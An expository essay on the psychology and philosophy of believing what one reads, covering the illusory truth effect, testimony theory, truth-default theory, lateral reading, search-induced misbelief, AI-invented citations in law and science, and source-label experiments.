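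People also overlook errors that they have the knowledge to catch. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. They seem to have missed the error because the two names are similar in meaning. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures with a story about water, and people do notice the mistake if the question names Nixon. Hurried reading doesn't explain the result, because the participants read the question aloud. Even a biologist might miss "cobalt" in place of "copper" in a passage about something else, because either metal would fit the sentence.

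Stories can make such errors last. Abendroth and Richter describe an experiment by Fazio and colleagues (2013) in which participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as which ocean is the largest. Two weeks later they read stories containing plausible mistakes about the same facts and then answered the questions again. Some who had known the right answer now gave the mistake from the story.

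Richter and colleagues accept that checks from memory can miss errors like these. Readers detect a conflict only if knowledge that bears on the claim comes to mind and they are fairly sure of it. Knowledge comes to mind more easily when it is connected to many other things a person knows, so an expert has an advantage over someone who has memorised a single fact. People absorbed in a story may also stop checking for a while. An evaluator who would pass an exam on a subject can therefore still approve a wrong answer about it.

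### Repetition and fluency

Repeating a claim can also make readers believe it more, even when they know enough to reject it. The usual explanation is that repetition increases fluency, and pictures may do so too. *The photo-truthiness effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) reports that people are more likely to believe a claim that appears beside a related photograph, even if the photograph is no evidence for it.

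Psychologists long assumed that repeating a claim affects people's belief in it only when they don't know whether it is true. *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) describes two models that make different predictions about this. In one, people consult their knowledge first and rely on how easy the claim is to process only when they have no relevant knowledge. In the other, they rely on ease first and consult their knowledge only if they can't judge the claim by its ease or they discount that ease.

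Suppose that 80 out of 100 readers know that the Pacific is the largest ocean, and that repeating a sentence makes it easy enough to read to sway one in ten of those who judge it by ease. If readers consult their knowledge first, repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" will sway only two of the 20 who don't know the answer. If they go by ease first, it will sway ten of the 100, including eight who know better. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that the ease-first model fitted their data well and the knowledge-first model did not.

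An earlier study found that repetition had no effect on belief in blatantly false claims such as "The Earth is a perfect square", but asking people only to choose between "true" and "false" may hide a small change. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains that if people call a set of statements true 90% of the time on average, the rates for repeated and new statements can differ by at most 20 percentage points. If the average is 5%, the limit is 10 points.

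Lacassagne and colleagues therefore used a scale from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true) and repeated some statements five times. Their 232 participants rated new statements, such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs", at −43.6 on average and repeated ones at −41.2. Repetition had a real but tiny effect, and participants still firmly rejected the claims. Only 53% rated the repeated statements higher, while 28% rated them lower. The researchers infer that some people are more susceptible to repetition than others. But each person rated only eight statements of each kind, so chance alone would produce some differences in both directions.

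Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024), in *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, found that repeating claims raised belief in them less when people had an extra task, such as counting the vowels in a word of each claim. If repetition worked because people failed to reject what they had read, distraction should have increased its effect. Perhaps people have to understand a claim before its repetition can influence them.

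Familiarity can't explain everything that exposure does. In *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, Mikell and Powell (2022) showed 300 people a quiz and warned them that some of its statements were false, such as the statement that no American astronaut had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. People who had seen such false statements later gave somewhat lower ratings to true facts that contradicted them, such as the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Familiarity should have raised those ratings. The effect was barely distinguishable from zero and about a third as large as among people who had been led to think the statements were facts. A second experiment found a larger effect. Oddly, the first experiment's main test of ordinary repetition found no effect.

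These results leave some room for Gilbert's view, since people seem to have drawn conclusions from statements that nobody had asserted. They also matter for evaluators, who may see the same false claim in several answers from one model. Treating each claim as a question might help a little. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, found that repetition still raised belief when people had first read the claims as questions, but by less.

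## The view that believing by default is reasonable

Whether people are right to believe what they read is a separate question from how they come to believe it. Whether they are right matters most for claims they cannot check from memory. A reader who doesn't know which metal colours a horseshoe crab's blood can believe what a passage says about it, doubt it or look it up. Defenders of the default-trust view think believing is usually the reasonable choice, even when the reader knows nothing about the author.

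### Reid and Burge on taking people's word

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid defended this kind of trust in a 1764 inquiry, reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*. Reid thought that two instincts make it possible to learn from others. The "principle of veracity" leads people to say what they think unless something tempts them to lie, and the "principle of credulity" disposes them to believe what others tell them.

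Reid argued that the disposition to believe what other people say cannot come from reasoning. If people learned to trust by reasoning from experience, children would believe nobody and the most experienced adults would be the most trusting. In fact trust is strongest in childhood, and experience teaches people when to withhold it. Reid added that if people had to examine every statement before believing it, most could not find reasons to believe "the thousandth part of what is told them", and nobody could teach a child anything.

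Reid went too far in saying that children's trust has no limit until somebody deceives them. Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill (2010), in *Children's Selective Learning from Others*, review research on how children learn and conclude that children treat information and informants with reasonable scepticism. According to Shieber's *Presumptivism*, children also quickly judge which of two strangers is more reliable and keep using that judgement. The point about teaching still holds, but it shows only that people need to trust much of what they hear, not which statements deserve trust.

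In the 1993 paper "Content Preservation", the philosopher Tyler Burge turned Reid's observation into a principle about what people have a right to believe. If someone presents a statement as true and you understand it, you may accept it unless you have stronger reasons not to. Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, explains that people can have this right without being able to defend it, just as they may rely on their eyes without a theory of vision. Only reasons available to the hearer can cancel this right.

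*Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) reconstructs Burge's argument for the principle in two steps. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because producing one takes beliefs and intentions. A rational source is in turn a sign of truth, because its beliefs are mostly true. One objection is that lying can be rational. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests, so a liar goes against part of reason even when the lie serves the liar's interests. Unless there is a sign of some special interest, the hearer may presume that the speaker is sincere.

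Graham accepts the principle but not this argument for it. Something can have a function without performing it reliably. The mechanism rabbits use to detect danger could give more false alarms than true ones and still keep enough rabbits alive. Reason might likewise have the function of presenting the truth even if people often fail to present it. If Graham is right, whether trust leads to true beliefs depends on how often people tell the truth, which could vary by setting.

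The argument is also harder to apply to a language model. A model can write intelligible sentences whether or not they are true, and RLHF trains it towards text that people approve of. Burge's principle offers readers little protection against false answers. Graham explains that hearers keep their right to believe even among habitual liars, as long as they have no reason for suspicion. A reader could therefore be entitled to believe a long series of plausible answers that are all wrong.

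### Fricker's case against gullibility

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls a general right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". A speaker deserves belief only if they are sincere and competent on the subject. Everyone who speaks a language knows that speakers can lack either quality, and that false statements are common on some subjects. The fact that somebody has said something is therefore not enough reason to believe it.

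Fricker therefore requires the hearer to monitor the speaker, which means being alert enough to notice and respond to any signs of untrustworthiness. The hearer doesn't have to investigate every speaker, and most monitoring happens without conscious thought. A hearer who is monitoring may presume that the speaker is sincere unless something suggests otherwise. The hearer may also presume competence, but only on subjects that people nearly always get right, such as their own name or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, the hearer needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

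For written text, this restriction on competence matters more than the advice to watch the speaker. People can't be counted on to know which metal is in a crab's blood, so on Fricker's account, a reader who knows nothing about the author isn't justified in believing a passage that says it is cobalt. The reader would be no more justified if the passage correctly said copper. This standard is demanding, since it would rule out many of the beliefs people get from anonymous web pages.

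Herbert replies that if the purpose of monitoring is to form true beliefs, people don't need it where most speakers are honest. Someone who wants a red marble from a jar of 90 red and 10 blue ones could inspect each marble, but they don't need to, because a blind draw will usually be red. Herbert thinks most speakers in everyday conversation are honest because liars risk resentment, a bad reputation and guilt.

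A supporter of monitoring could say that monitoring is still the more reliable method. Herbert answers that knowledge requires a reliable method, not the best one available. Calculators are more reliable than mental arithmetic, but a person who adds up a bill correctly in their head still knows the total.

This reply works only if the jar really is mostly red, meaning that most statements are true. Herbert's argument for that is about honesty, and honest people can be wrong. Social pressure may stop a neighbour from lying about which metal is in crab blood, but the neighbour may still not know. When the subject is difficult, or nobody has measured the source's record, a hearer can't assume that most statements are true, and it is hard to avoid Fricker's demand for some evidence of competence.

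### Truth-default theory

The communication researcher Timothy Levine reached a position close to Reid's through experiments on lying. He at first saw people's readiness to believe as lazy thinking and as the reason they are bad at detecting lies, but later considered it useful. He had planned to call his theory "Truth Bias Theory" but replaced "bias" with "default", partly because "bias" sounds like a criticism. The theory draws partly on Gilbert's work.

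According to truth-default theory, people believe what they hear without considering whether it might be false, until something triggers suspicion. The trigger may be a motive to lie, behaviour that seems dishonest, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from somebody else. Levine writes that passive belief is right most of the time but leaves people open to occasional deceit.

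In a typical experiment, students watch short videos of strangers, half of whom are lying, and judge each one. Across many studies, average accuracy is just under 54%, according to Levine, when guessing would give 50%. Herbert quotes a review of 384 research samples which found that professionals and long-term acquaintances also scored within a few points of 50%. Because people answer "truth" more often than "lie", they judge true messages more accurately than false ones. Their overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix:

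accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of messages that are true) + (accuracy on lies × share that are lies)

In 1999, Levine and colleagues tested their prediction that people would judge statements more accurately when more of the statements were true. They recorded two students making six true and six false statements each, then cut the recordings into sequences in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the statements were true. Viewers' accuracy rose with the share of true statements, as predicted.

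The table compares someone who believes everything with an imaginary listener who recognises 70% of truths and 38% of lies, an average of 54%.

| Share of honest messages | Accuracy of the listener who judges each message | Accuracy of someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46% | 25% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 75% | 62% | 75% |
| 95% | 68% | 95% |

Once more than about 56% of messages are honest, the listener would do better to believe them all than to judge each one. Judging catches some lies but also rejects 30% of truths, and when lies are rare, the rejected truths far outnumber the caught lies. This is good support for believing by default, but it treats rejecting a truth and believing a lie as equally bad. Believing a false claim about a drug dose is more serious than rejecting a true story about a colleague's holiday.

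These experiments test whether people can spot a lying stranger from behaviour, which is only part of what Fricker means by monitoring. In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker argues that the experiments are not strong evidence against the idea that people screen speakers effectively in daily life, using what they know about the speakers and their situation. Levine's own list of triggers includes that kind of knowledge. But the fact that the experiments don't rule out effective screening is not evidence that it happens.

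A language model's answer gives the reader few of these triggers. It has no tone of voice or nervous manner, and the reader usually sees no motive to deceive. A well-written wrong answer often contradicts neither itself nor anything the reader knows, so the reader will keep believing it unless someone else warns them. Believing by default is useful only when most of what a person reads is correct.

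### When an outside check pays

People who need information have to accept some risk of error to get it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out. How much risk they should accept depends on what it would cost to reduce it. Let p be the chance that a claim is false, d the chance that an outside check would reveal this, L the loss from believing the claim if it is false, and c the cost of the check. The check pays when

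p × d × L > c

The left side is the expected loss that the check prevents. The rule assumes that a reader who finds the error avoids the whole loss, and that the check never makes a true claim look false.

Suppose that checking a claim takes 5 minutes and reveals 80% of false claims, and that believing a false one wastes 50 minutes. If 2% of claims are false, a check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.8 minutes on average, much less than the 5 minutes it takes. If 30% are false, it saves 12 minutes. Checking saves more time than it takes only if more than 12.5% of claims are false.

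At the 2% rate, a 5-minute check is worthwhile only if the loss from an error would exceed about five hours. Patients checking a drug dose may well face a loss that large. Fricker similarly says that when it matters a great deal whether a statement is true, people are less ready to accept it without looking into the speaker's credentials.

A quick check can be less worthwhile than a slow one. If clicking a link takes one minute but reveals only one false claim in ten, it is worthwhile only when more than 20% of claims are false. If Richter and colleagues are right, checking a claim against memory takes almost no effort, so a reader should always do it. But on an unfamiliar subject, a memory check reveals almost no false claims.

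The rule also shows how a sensible person can check too little. An evaluator paid per answer bears the cost of checking, while the loss from a wrong approval falls mostly on the developer and the model's users. L may therefore be nearly zero for the evaluator, in which case no check is worthwhile, however often the model is wrong.

### What polished writing used to reveal

To use the rule, readers need a rough estimate of p. They can learn how often a source is wrong if they later find out which of its claims were false, but many never do. Readers without this feedback have to estimate p from whatever they can see, including how well the text is written, and they can go on trusting an unreliable AI assistant.

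Believing plausible text without checking it was once reasonable. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, explain why with the theory of costly signals, which economists apply to job markets and biologists to animal displays. A signal is trustworthy only if it is too hard to fake. Polished prose used to take education and hours of editing, so people who could produce it were more likely to be competent in other ways. A language model now gives anyone the same polish with almost no effort, so experts and people who know nothing about a subject can submit text that looks the same.

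To see how this could change the decision to check, suppose that half of all authors are competent and 2% of their claims are false, while 30% of the other authors' claims are false. Before language models, 80% of the competent authors and 20% of the others write polished text. Afterwards, the figures are 95% and 90%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the author of a polished text is competent | 80% | 51% |
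| Chance that a claim in it is false | 7.6% | 15.6% |
| Average time a check saves | 3.0 minutes | 6.2 minutes |

A 5-minute check becomes worthwhile only after the change. A reader who still treats polish as a sign of competence will estimate p at 7.6% and wrongly skip the check. The reader could not detect this mistake from the text, which looks the same as before.

The clearest evidence that the signal has weakened comes from job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), the economists Anais Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website for hiring freelancers. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who had tailored their application to the job before language models arrived, but not afterwards. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that if written applications revealed nothing about ability, employers would hire the most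 able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

These employers apparently noticed the change and stopped rewarding tailored applications. That protects them from one mistake, but it doesn't restore the lost information. They also hire repeatedly and see the work that follows, which are advantages most readers lack.

Zhang and colleagues showed 81 people without expert knowledge of the subjects short academic summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some summaries were accurate. Others were fabricated in the same scholarly style, with inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. Readers rated the summaries on a scale from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). When the summaries carried no label or other signal, the fabricated ones averaged 6.28 and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant.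 One participant explained that the texts "sound believable and well written".

The result fits the argument about polish but is weak evidence for it. Every accurate summary shown without a signal was about quantum computing, while the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha. Readers may have found quantum computing harder to believe. The researchers also didn't include badly written summaries, so the experiment can't show how much polish affected the ratings. It does show that non-experts can give fabricated text fairly high ratings when they get no warning beyond the text itself.

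### Refusing arguments one cannot assess

Readers may also follow every step of a long argument, find no fault and still have no idea whether the conclusion is true. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discusses this problem in the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, whose title adapts a psychological term for giving up after repeated failure.

Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a drastically different chronology of ancient history, and finding the case convincing. The rebuttals were convincing too, and so were the replies to the rebuttals. Other unorthodox writers argued just as well for theories that contradicted Velikovsky's and each other's. These theories could not all be right, so being convinced by an argument on this subject was evidently little evidence that it was right. Alexander decided to stop acting on such arguments and to accept what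 most historians think.

The reasoning behind this policy is sound. A convincing argument is evidence for a theory only if the reader finds arguments for true theories convincing more often than arguments for false ones. Suppose a reader thinks an unorthodox theory has a 5% chance of being true. If 90% of true theories and 90% of false ones come with a case that this reader can't fault, reading such a case should leave the estimate at 5%. If only 50% of false theories came with one, the estimate should rise to about 9%. A better writer, human or machine, can bring the two percentages closer together by making convincing cases for more false theories.

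Constantin meant "default to null" for passages a reader did not understand. Alexander's policy applies to arguments the reader understands but cannot answer, so it is more useful against coherent text. But it is still a form of trust. Alexander relies on historians, and so needs a way to tell who the experts are and what they agree on. Alexander also acknowledges that if everyone followed the policy, nobody would discover that the experts were wrong, so it is good that some people take strange arguments seriously.

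Evaluators often can't follow the policy. Someone comparing two long answers on an unfamiliar subject may have no consensus to rely on. If the form has no option for "I can't tell", the evaluator has to choose between the arguments and may well prefer the more convincing one.

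## How often readers look beyond the text

Readers who can't test a claim from memory can still look it up. Most internet users say they check facts online at least once a day, according to *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023). Even if they do, one check a day covers a small share of what a person reads. Records of what people click on give a rough idea of the size of that share.

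### Clicks on sources

Wikipedia makes checking easy, since most of its references link to the source. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) logged readers' clicks on references in the English edition for four weeks in spring 2019. It left out editors and bots, and compared the clicks with a one-third sample of page views, about 1.5 billion. Readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of views of pages with linked references. The rate was 0.56% on computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. Computer users can also see a source's title by resting the cursor on a footnote number, and they did so in 1.4% of views.

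Many of these clicks probably came from readers who wanted to learn more rather than check the article. Readers clicked references more than twice as often in short articles as in long ones (0.68% against 0.27%), and when an article grew, its click rate tended to fall. They were especially likely to click references about births, deaths and marriages. The researchers infer that people mostly follow a reference when the article lacks something they want to know.

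Google's AI summaries also list their sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of them produced an AI summary. Nearly nine in ten summaries cited at least three sources, but users clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there was none.

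The summaries may not have caused the difference between 8% and 15%. Google showed them more often for long searches and for questions, which a sentence or two can often answer. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to see which summaries appeared, so some users will have seen something different. Neither problem is likely to hide many clicks on the cited sources.

*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) examined more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 that contained links. People had shared about 75% of forwarded links without clicking on them first. According to Penn State, S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, had assumed that people read and thought about what they shared.

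Users were more likely to share political content without clicking on it when it matched their own views. They may feel less need to read a claim that already seems right, or they may share it to show which side they are on. Sharing a headline doesn't prove that someone believes it, and some people will have read the article elsewhere.

### Why a missing click is hard to interpret

Click records understate how often people check, because readers may also check a claim by opening a new tab or asking a colleague. Readers who ignore a reference may also already know that the claim is true, or not care whether it is. A biologist who already knows that horseshoe crab blood contains copper has no reason to click a reference for it.

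Checking would still be rare even if reference clicks missed most of it. If, for every Wikipedia reader who clicks a reference, nine others checked the article in some other way, readers would be checking in only about 3% of page views. Given the rule for when checking is worthwhile, checking this rarely may be sensible for a mostly accurate encyclopedia and a reader with little at stake.

### Lateral reading

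Professional fact-checkers often ignore a page's own references at first. They leave the page almost immediately, opening new tabs alongside it to find out what others say about its publisher. This habit is called lateral reading. Most other people read vertically, staying on the page and judging it by its appearance and content.

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. In one task, participants had up to five minutes each for two articles about bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The researchers gave two points for a specific and correct description of a site,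 one for a vague one and none for a wrong one. The average scores were:

| | American College of Pediatricians | American Academy of Pediatrics |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Students | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Every fact-checker considered the Academy more reliable. Historians often thought both sites were reliable, and most students preferred the College, whose site had an official-looking logo and the motto "Best for Children". One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name. Its Wikipedia entry described the split and linked to newspaper and advocacy reports about the group. The fact-checker returned to the article after 80 seconds.

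The sample was small, and the scoring rewarded establishing who is behind a site, which fact-checkers do at work. This differs somewhat from judging a claim, since an unreliable organisation can publish an accurate article. Still, the gaps are very large, and the historians also judge sources professionally. Their training, mostly in archives of printed documents, didn't lead them to leave the web page.

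Other people can learn the habit, at least in school. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg and other colleagues reported a trial in high-school government classes in one US school district. Students who had six lessons on lateral reading improved more at judging online sources than students in ordinary classes. But they knew the test was about evaluating sources, so the result is only weak evidence of whether they check when nobody asks them to.

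A language model's answer has no publisher whose reputation would settle whether it is right, so a lateral reader has to search for the claim itself.

### When a search makes a false claim more convincing

Searching for a claim can lead readers to sources that repeat the same error. Wineburg and McGrew mention a Virginia history textbook for ten-year-olds that said thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy, some of them under Stonewall Jackson. No evidence supports this. The textbook's author had done the research online, using sources that included the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans.

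Aslett and colleagues tested the effect of searching in five experiments with Americans. In the first, they recruited 3,006 people and showed them popular news articles less than 48 hours old. They encouraged a random half to search online before judging whether each article was true. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles to provide the right answers. People in the search group were 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true. The other experiments gave similar results:

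| Experiment | Change in false articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. New articles, same people before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3. The same articles as in 2, three to six months later | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. New articles about COVID-19, same people before and after | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
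| 5. New articles, separate groups, search required | +10.7 points | +15.0 points |

In experiment 2, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed an article changed their answer to "false". Experiments 2 to 4 compared people only with their own earlier answers, so being asked twice may explain part of the change. In experiments 1 and 5, which don't have this weakness, searching raised belief in true articles as well as false ones, so it mainly made people readier to answer "true". An evaluator who searches in the same way could have a higher hit rate but also a higher false positive rate.

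Aslett and colleagues suspect that many searches fell into "data voids", topics on which a search engine finds little except unreliable pages. This happens when reputable outlets haven't covered a story and low-quality sites have copied it from each other. In experiment 5, a browser plug-in recorded the first ten Google results. Among people searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. Searching raised false belief among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones.

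The quality of search results varied with the terms people used. When people pasted in a false article's headline or address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches with that phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. The researchers didn't assign people to good or bad results, so those who got bad ones may have differed in other ways. For example, people who scored lower on digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline.

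Searching can also help readers judge a text. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the content of misleading videos as somewhat less credible after an internet search, at 1.9 on average instead of 2.2. A search should also work well for a settled fact, such as the metal in a horseshoe crab's blood, because reliable pages on it have existed for years. Searching is most likely to mislead readers when a claim is new or when only unreliable sites discuss it. Tools that bring evidence to evaluators can have the same problem.

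### Invented citations that got past professionals

Lawyers and researchers have a duty to check the sources they cite. Language models sometimes invent sources, and anyone can look up whether a source exists, so invented citations are a field test of how well these professionals check.

The best-known legal case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York federal court decided in June 2023. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers for a man suing an airline had used ChatGPT for research, partly because their subscription to a legal database gave them little access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned these, the man's lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

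Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations, which contained 2,334 cases by November 2026. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), the quarterly count fell during 2026 from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so the total is a poor measure of how lawyers behave.

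The database also consists almost entirely of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it omits fake citations that nobody noticed. The count could rise because judges check more, or fall because the remaining errors are harder to spot. The database also doesn't measure what share of invented citations lawyers catch before filing.

Counts from research conferences are also incomplete, because they include only the invented citations that someone found. Ansari reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 contained them. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers were from the most recent conference. The authors and reviewers at these conferences are experts on the systems that produce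 such errors.

Audits of whole collections can find fabricated references even when no reader has become suspicious. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by computer. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers cited a non-existent paper in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the team had flagged remained uncorrected.

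Automated screening needs checking too. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, examined 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed only 30 as invented. The audit was deliberately cautious, so the true number may be higher. One of the 30 had a real title and the right conference but listed the wrong authors, all prominent in the field.

Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted online before peer review) to their published versions and found that about 85% of the invented references were still there. This is the closest thing to a failure rate for reviewers, but it leaves out papers that journals rejected, perhaps because of their references, so reviewers may catch somewhat more than it suggests. Reviewers may also never have tried to look the references up.

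Two other findings by Zhao and colleagues help explain why so many invented references survive. They are spread thinly, with a few in each of many papers. They are also plausible. When the names on an invented reference matched real researchers, those researchers had on average 69% more publications than researchers named on comparable genuine references. A reviewer who recognises a leading name has little reason to suspect the title.

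Looking up every reference would also be tedious. By August 2025, about 0.27% of references in one large collection of biomedical papers were invented, so a reviewer would have to look up roughly 370 on average to find one, which would take about six hours at a minute each. Authors can check more easily, because they can look up each reference as they add it. But Google Scholar now lists some non-existent works because other papers cite them, so even a search can mislead authors.

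### What readers' behaviour says about the three accounts

None of these studies measured belief at the moment of reading, so they can't confirm or refute the immediate-belief view. They are evidence against the idea that people accept false claims mainly because they lack the time or attention to reject them. Most of Wineburg and McGrew's students chose the wrong site even though they had several minutes, no second task and an instruction to judge the sites. The fact-checkers did better in less time because they knew where to look.

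The knowledge-check view explains well how reviewers can miss invented citations. Nobody remembers every paper in a field, so a made-up title by a familiar author conflicts with nothing a reviewer knows. The view gives no reason to expect readers to compensate by looking things up, and the click records suggest that they seldom do. The historians' scores suggest that general expertise is not a reliable substitute for checking, since the information they needed about the College was on other websites.

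The default-trust view describes the behaviour best. People rarely look beyond a text unless something prompts them, and Wikipedia readers seem to do so more often because they need more information than because they doubt what they read. Whether they are right to trust the text depends on what they could lose if it is wrong. A Wikipedia reader who is just curious can reasonably skip the references, but a lawyer can look up a case in minutes and risks a fine and the client's claim by not checking. For readers in between, the fact-checker's 80 seconds suggest that a useful check can take less time than they might think, if somebody reliable has already written about the subject.

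## What a source label does to belief

A source label is a stated origin attached to a text, such as "scientist", "human expert" or "AI-generated". Reading one takes no effort, whereas fact-checkers have to leave the page and search to find out who is behind a website. To measure a label's effect, psychologists give people the same text under different labels, so any difference in belief must come from the label.

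### Trusted and distrusted authors

For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students four articles on current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. For the submarine article, this was either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had. The researchers asked for the students' opinions five days before the reading, in what looked like an unrelated survey, then again immediately afterward and four weeks later.

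The main results come from 61 students who attended all three sessions. The first two rows of the table give the share of cases in which opinions moved towards the article's position, minus the share in which they moved away.

| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net change of opinion, straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net change of opinion, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |
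| Fact questions answered correctly, straight after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |

The students learned about as much from *Pravda* as from Oppenheimer, but were less likely to accept what they learned. The effect varied by topic. The submarine article produced a net change of 36% under Oppenheimer's name and none under *Pravda*'s. An article on the future of cinemas was slightly more persuasive under a distrusted gossip columnist's name than under *Fortune* magazine's. Each of these figures is based on about 30 readings, so the differences between topics are uncertain.

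Four weeks later, the advantage of the trusted sources had disappeared. Hovland and Weiss suggest that students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source when they gave their opinions. Forgetting alone doesn't explain this, because more than half could name the source when asked. This resembles the explanation of Gilbert's results in which people remember a statement but lose the label "false". It is also a reason to doubt that a label that works at first will still work a month later.

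### When the author changes what a passage means

Earlier psychologists treated the effect of a respected name as a kind of blind deference. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), Muzafer Sherif reported experiments in which 228 people ranked prose passages by literary quality. Each passage carried the name of a well-known author, but a single author had written them all. Passages with more admired names tended to rank higher. Irving Lorge similarly found that people agreed more with political quotations when they thought a more respected figure had said them.

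The psychologist Solomon Asch argued in the 1940s that in such experiments the label changes what people are judging, not their opinion of the same thing. He gave two groups of students a passage saying that the old capitalism of low wages and no collective bargaining was gone forever, and asked them what it meant. Students who thought the union leader Harry Bridges had written it read it as describing what workers had won and would defend. Those who thought the author was Eric Johnston, president of the US Chamber of Commerce, read it as describing a policy that would serve enlightened business. A student could reasonably agree with one of these claims and reject the other.

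A source label can change how much readers trust a claim or what they think it means, and a belief rating alone doesn't show which. Suppose a report says that a treatment had "a significant effect". A statistician probably means that chance is an unlikely explanation, while an advertiser probably means that the effect is large. A reader who believes the statistician and doubts the advertiser may trust both equally but understand them differently. To find out, a researcher has to ask people what the text means as well as whether they believe it.

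Students' answers to Hovland and Weiss's fact questions suggest that they took in the same information whatever the source, but don't show whether they understood the conclusions in the same way. The source's name came at the end, so it probably had little influence on the first reading, but students could still reinterpret the article once they saw the name.

Vague text leaves more room for reinterpretation than specific text. "This protein contains cobalt" means much the same whoever says it, but "results vary between patients" can seem prudent when attributed to a doctor and evasive when attributed to a chatbot.

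Asch also had a more practical criticism of Sherif's experiment. The passages were so alike that people asked to rank them had little except the names to judge by. They may have wondered which passages they were supposed to prefer. The same criticism applies to any experiment in which the label is the most noticeable difference between the texts.

### A scientist and a guru

In the largest modern experiment, *The Einstein effect* (2022), Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two impressive-sounding but meaningless statements. One came with the name and photograph of a scientist in front of a chalkboard, and the other with those of a spiritual guru against a starry background. The researchers varied which statement went with which man. Participants rated the credibility of each statement from 1 to 7.

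Participants rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points higher than the other man's on average, with a 95% credible interval of 0.60 to 0.79. They rated the scientist's higher in every country. The preference was weaker among religious people, at about 0.5 points for someone one standard deviation more religious than average. To check whether people were reacting to the contrast between the two men, the researchers also analysed only the first statement each person saw. The difference was slightly larger, at 0.83 points.

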